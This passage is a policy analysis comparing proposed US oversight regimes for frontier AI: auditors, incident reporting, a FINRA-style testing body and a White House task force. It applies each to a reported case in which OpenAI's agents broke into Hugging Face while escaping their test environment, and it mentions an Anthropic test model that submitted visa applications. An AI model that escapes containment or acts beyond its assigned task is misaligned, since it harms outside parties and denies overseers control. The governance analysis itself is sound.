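Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and be audited every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine the developer's systems. If the auditor learned something that undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to tell CAISI within seven days. The FTC's first orders against Facebook did not give the company's assessor such clear rights or duties.

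The draft also defines an incident better than California does. Loss of control or a failure of a model's safeguards would count even without an injury. Under the draft, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

The auditor's judgement would be harder to defend, because the auditor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how likely an agent is to escape a test environment, but deciding how much economic benefit would justify that risk is a political choice. The draft would leave that choice to a private firm hired by the developer, creating a conflict of interest like that of credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate. The draft requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, but CAISI would have to work out what that means for a firm that developers pay.

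Transformer points out that developers would not have to follow the auditor's advice. They would still be bound by their own safety frameworks, and the Commerce secretary could set risk thresholds by regulation. A recommendation would therefore become binding only if Commerce turned it into a rule or the developer's framework already required it.

The draft would let victims of a catastrophe sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and an auditor that had met its legal duties could not be liable. This protection might persuade good firms to enter the market, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But it would leave CAISI's power to revoke licences as the main check on careless auditors.

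States could no longer regulate AI development specifically, though they could still apply general laws and regulate models after deployment. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. That would preserve part of the fallback that states now provide if a president decides not to act. But a federal lawsuit would block or suspend a state's case over the same violations, and a lenient federal settlement might end it altogether.

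The main provisions would expire three years after enactment. If the first audit came at the end of the first year, a developer would undergo only about four audits before those provisions expired. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the draft by July. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a new Congress would almost certainly have to start again.

A narrower bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would leave CAISI as a voluntary tester with no power to make or enforce rules. It too will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. Under the bill, the centre's director "may" publish evaluations, which would give some legal support for publishing them but not require it. CAISI could also hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

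Both bills would stop federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISI. This is presumably meant to encourage candour, as in aviation, but the FAA can act on facts that an NTSB investigation uncovers. Under the narrower bill, if a developer showed CAISI that its test environments were insecure, no regulator could use that information to make the developer fix them.

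The Great American AI Act's ban on using companies' information to regulate them might conflict with the duty it would give CAISI, in the same section, to refer some audit findings to the attorney general. A developer could argue that the ban covered the audit evidence. The attorney general would have a good answer, since Congress would be unlikely to create a referral system and forbid its use, but the developer could litigate the point for months.

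### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis published his proposal for a standards body on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Both plans used FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises, as their template. The new industry-funded body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would eventually have to submit their models to the body in order to sell them in the United States.

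The body is attractive because it could pay more than a government agency and change its tests without a formal rule-making process. Nguyen and colleagues think the form could work, but worry about its design. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry representatives, yet critics fear that even public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Stock exchanges and brokers rarely produce national security secrets, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The public might learn very little if intelligence agencies took over the body's work to protect it, but without those agencies, testers might miss capabilities that a foreign government would find first.

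Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that allies would accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. They want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protected funding for tests of how AI affects rights such as privacy.

Measurement is probably their hardest objection to answer. Models soon reach top scores on existing tests, results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. They would therefore have the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model at a single point in time. That fits the 2026 incidents, which involved faults in how companies ran tests. But assessors approved Google's and Facebook's privacy processes, so the body would still have to try to break the controls it was certifying.

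Frazier (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, arguing that self-regulation tends to turn into government regulation. When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the commission ready to step in. After repeated failures, Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975. The SEC now reviews many decisions by self-regulatory bodies.

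Part of the reason is constitutional. Congress generally cannot give a private organisation coercive power over companies without close government supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body that could keep a developer out of the market would face the same challenge. If its testers found a serious danger two days before a planned release, they might need a federal agency's approval to stop it. Adding more review would further reduce the private body's speed advantage.

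Frazier would divide the work by subject. A private testing body for cyber risks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the system covered and set a minimum standard for all the testers. Only the government could compel disclosure, impose penalties or block a release. Congress would set deadlines for the government's decisions and decide whether a company could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

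Keeping coercion in public hands is the most convincing part of this plan, because it avoids the constitutional problem and lets private testers concentrate on testing. The division by subject is less convincing. The Hugging Face intrusion was a cyberattack, but it also involved a model pursuing its task in ways its developer had not intended. A cyber tester could study how the agents broke in without asking why they tried. Frazier assigns questions that cross subjects to CAISI, but mainly for setting thresholds and standards rather than for investigating incidents. Frazier also acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient tester, as mortgage lenders did with bank supervisors.

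The White House had not created such a body by early December. Its most visible action since July has been to seek voluntary commitments from companies and set up a task force to follow up on them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that tries to coordinate agencies without changing their powers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

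The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, including how to keep models under control. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

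It also follows up the one-page White House accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord contains no penalties, though the president has called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

In December the companies agreed to a schedule. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. But the schedule sets no date for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor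 model safety’*.

This is much faster than legislation. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while the Great American AI Act would allow a year after enactment. But the companies choose the auditors, and none of the commitments with deadlines requires them to show the government what the auditors find. The FTC could demand an audit report for its investigation, though a company that expected this might give its auditor a narrower task.

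Ferguson's two roles are almost the opposite of the aviation split. He helps lead the body that wants developers to report their mistakes, and he also runs the FTC, which is investigating two of those developers. This could speed up enforcement, because the FTC would not have to rely on journalists to discover incidents. It could also make companies' lawyers cautious about what the companies report. The Force has warned that it will not tolerate late notification, but it has not said what counts as late or what the consequence would be.

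### The Hugging Face intrusion under each design

The table applies each design to OpenAI's case, as if the design had been fully operating in July 2026. The FINRA-style column is the least certain, because the proposals leave many details open.

| | California's SB 53 | Draft Great American AI Act | FINRA-style body | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the incident? | No state office, because the incident falls below the threshold | CAISI, and state attorneys general who have opted in | The standards body, if its rules cover testing before release | The Force, through its reporting system |
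| How soon? | Within 15 days if the incident had qualified | Within 15 days of discovery | Undecided | "Immediately", with no fixed number of hours |
| Who can demand the logs? | Attorney general, by subpoena | The licensed auditor; CAISI can ask for the audit's supporting material | The body, under its membership terms | The FTC, by civil investigative demand |
| Who can interpret them? | No technical office has this duty | The auditor and CAISI | The body's own testers | The company's auditor, or CAISI if the Force asks |
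| Who can compel a change? | A court, if the attorney general proves a violation | A court, at the request of the federal or a state attorney general | The body, subject to review by a federal agency | A court, if the FTC proves a violation; otherwise only the company itself |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Exclusion from the US market, once participation is compulsory | None under the accord, and usually none from the FTC for a first violation |

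The penalties in the first two columns apply if a developer reports late, misleads the public or fails to follow its own safety framework. Neither law makes it illegal to lose control of a model. Under the federal draft, a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million. In California the maximum would probably be $1 million, even if the report was a year late.

The deadlines are also looser than they seem. OpenAI told the public about the intrusion on 21 July. If it had discovered the intrusion that day, a 15-day limit would have run until 5 August, so CAISI could have learned of it from the news without OpenAI breaking the law. It is unclear, too, when a company "discovers" an incident. An OpenAI team had seen early signs nearly two months before the announcement. A law could start the clock when any employee has good reason to suspect a reportable incident, which would give companies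 a reason to pass warnings quickly to the people who file the reports.

### Where a handover could fail

The most urgent reports could go to people who cannot understand them. Under the federal draft, a developer that discovered an imminent risk of death would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency but 15 days to tell CAISI. If a model was helping someone make a pathogen, the police might hear about it two weeks before the government's own AI specialists did. California's 24-hour rule lets the developer report to any appropriate authority, which might not be the emergency services office. Sending the same notice to the police and the technical body would fix this with almost no extra work.

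Evidence can also be lost when one body tests and another enforces. An auditor might conclude that a developer's containment was poor, but a prosecutor needs logs, a witness who can explain them and a rule that the developer broke. Aviation rules require companies to preserve records after a reportable event even if nobody is hurt. An AI law could require developers to keep complete logs of hacking tests and to preserve them as soon as an agent left its test environment. Without this duty, a company might delete the logs as a matter of routine before anyone with the power to subpoena them knew they existed.

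Protecting companies that volunteer information makes it harder to split testing from enforcement. A developer will probably tell the tester less if the enforcer can use everything it says. But if the enforcer can use none of it, a developer could make a dangerous practice harder to punish by disclosing it to the tester first. A reasonable compromise would protect the developer's own analysis of what went wrong, but not the underlying logs or anything the law already required the developer to report.

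Rule-makers may pay little attention to what testers find, as the Commerce Department seems to have done when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The department could also fail to act after CAISI found a serious fault. The Great American AI Act would require CAISI to recommend changes to Congress every year, but nobody would have to respond. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" each year, but its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face case.

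A duty to reply, like the one in aviation, would expose this kind of neglect. Aviation's ninety days would be too long for a fault in a model already on sale, so the deadline would have to depend on how dangerous the fault is. The reply would also need to be public unless it could help an attacker, because a secret refusal would put no pressure on the official who made it.

Finally, with every additional body, a developer has one more office to notify. An incident in San Francisco could involve California, New York, the Super Intelligence Force and the European Commission, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline. Large developers can handle the paperwork, but their engineers may spend the first hours of an emergency working out who needs which form. Each office may also assume that another is dealing with the problem. The NTSB avoids some of this confusion because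 the law generally gives its investigations priority over those of other federal agencies. None of the four AI designs puts one body in charge when several have received the same report.
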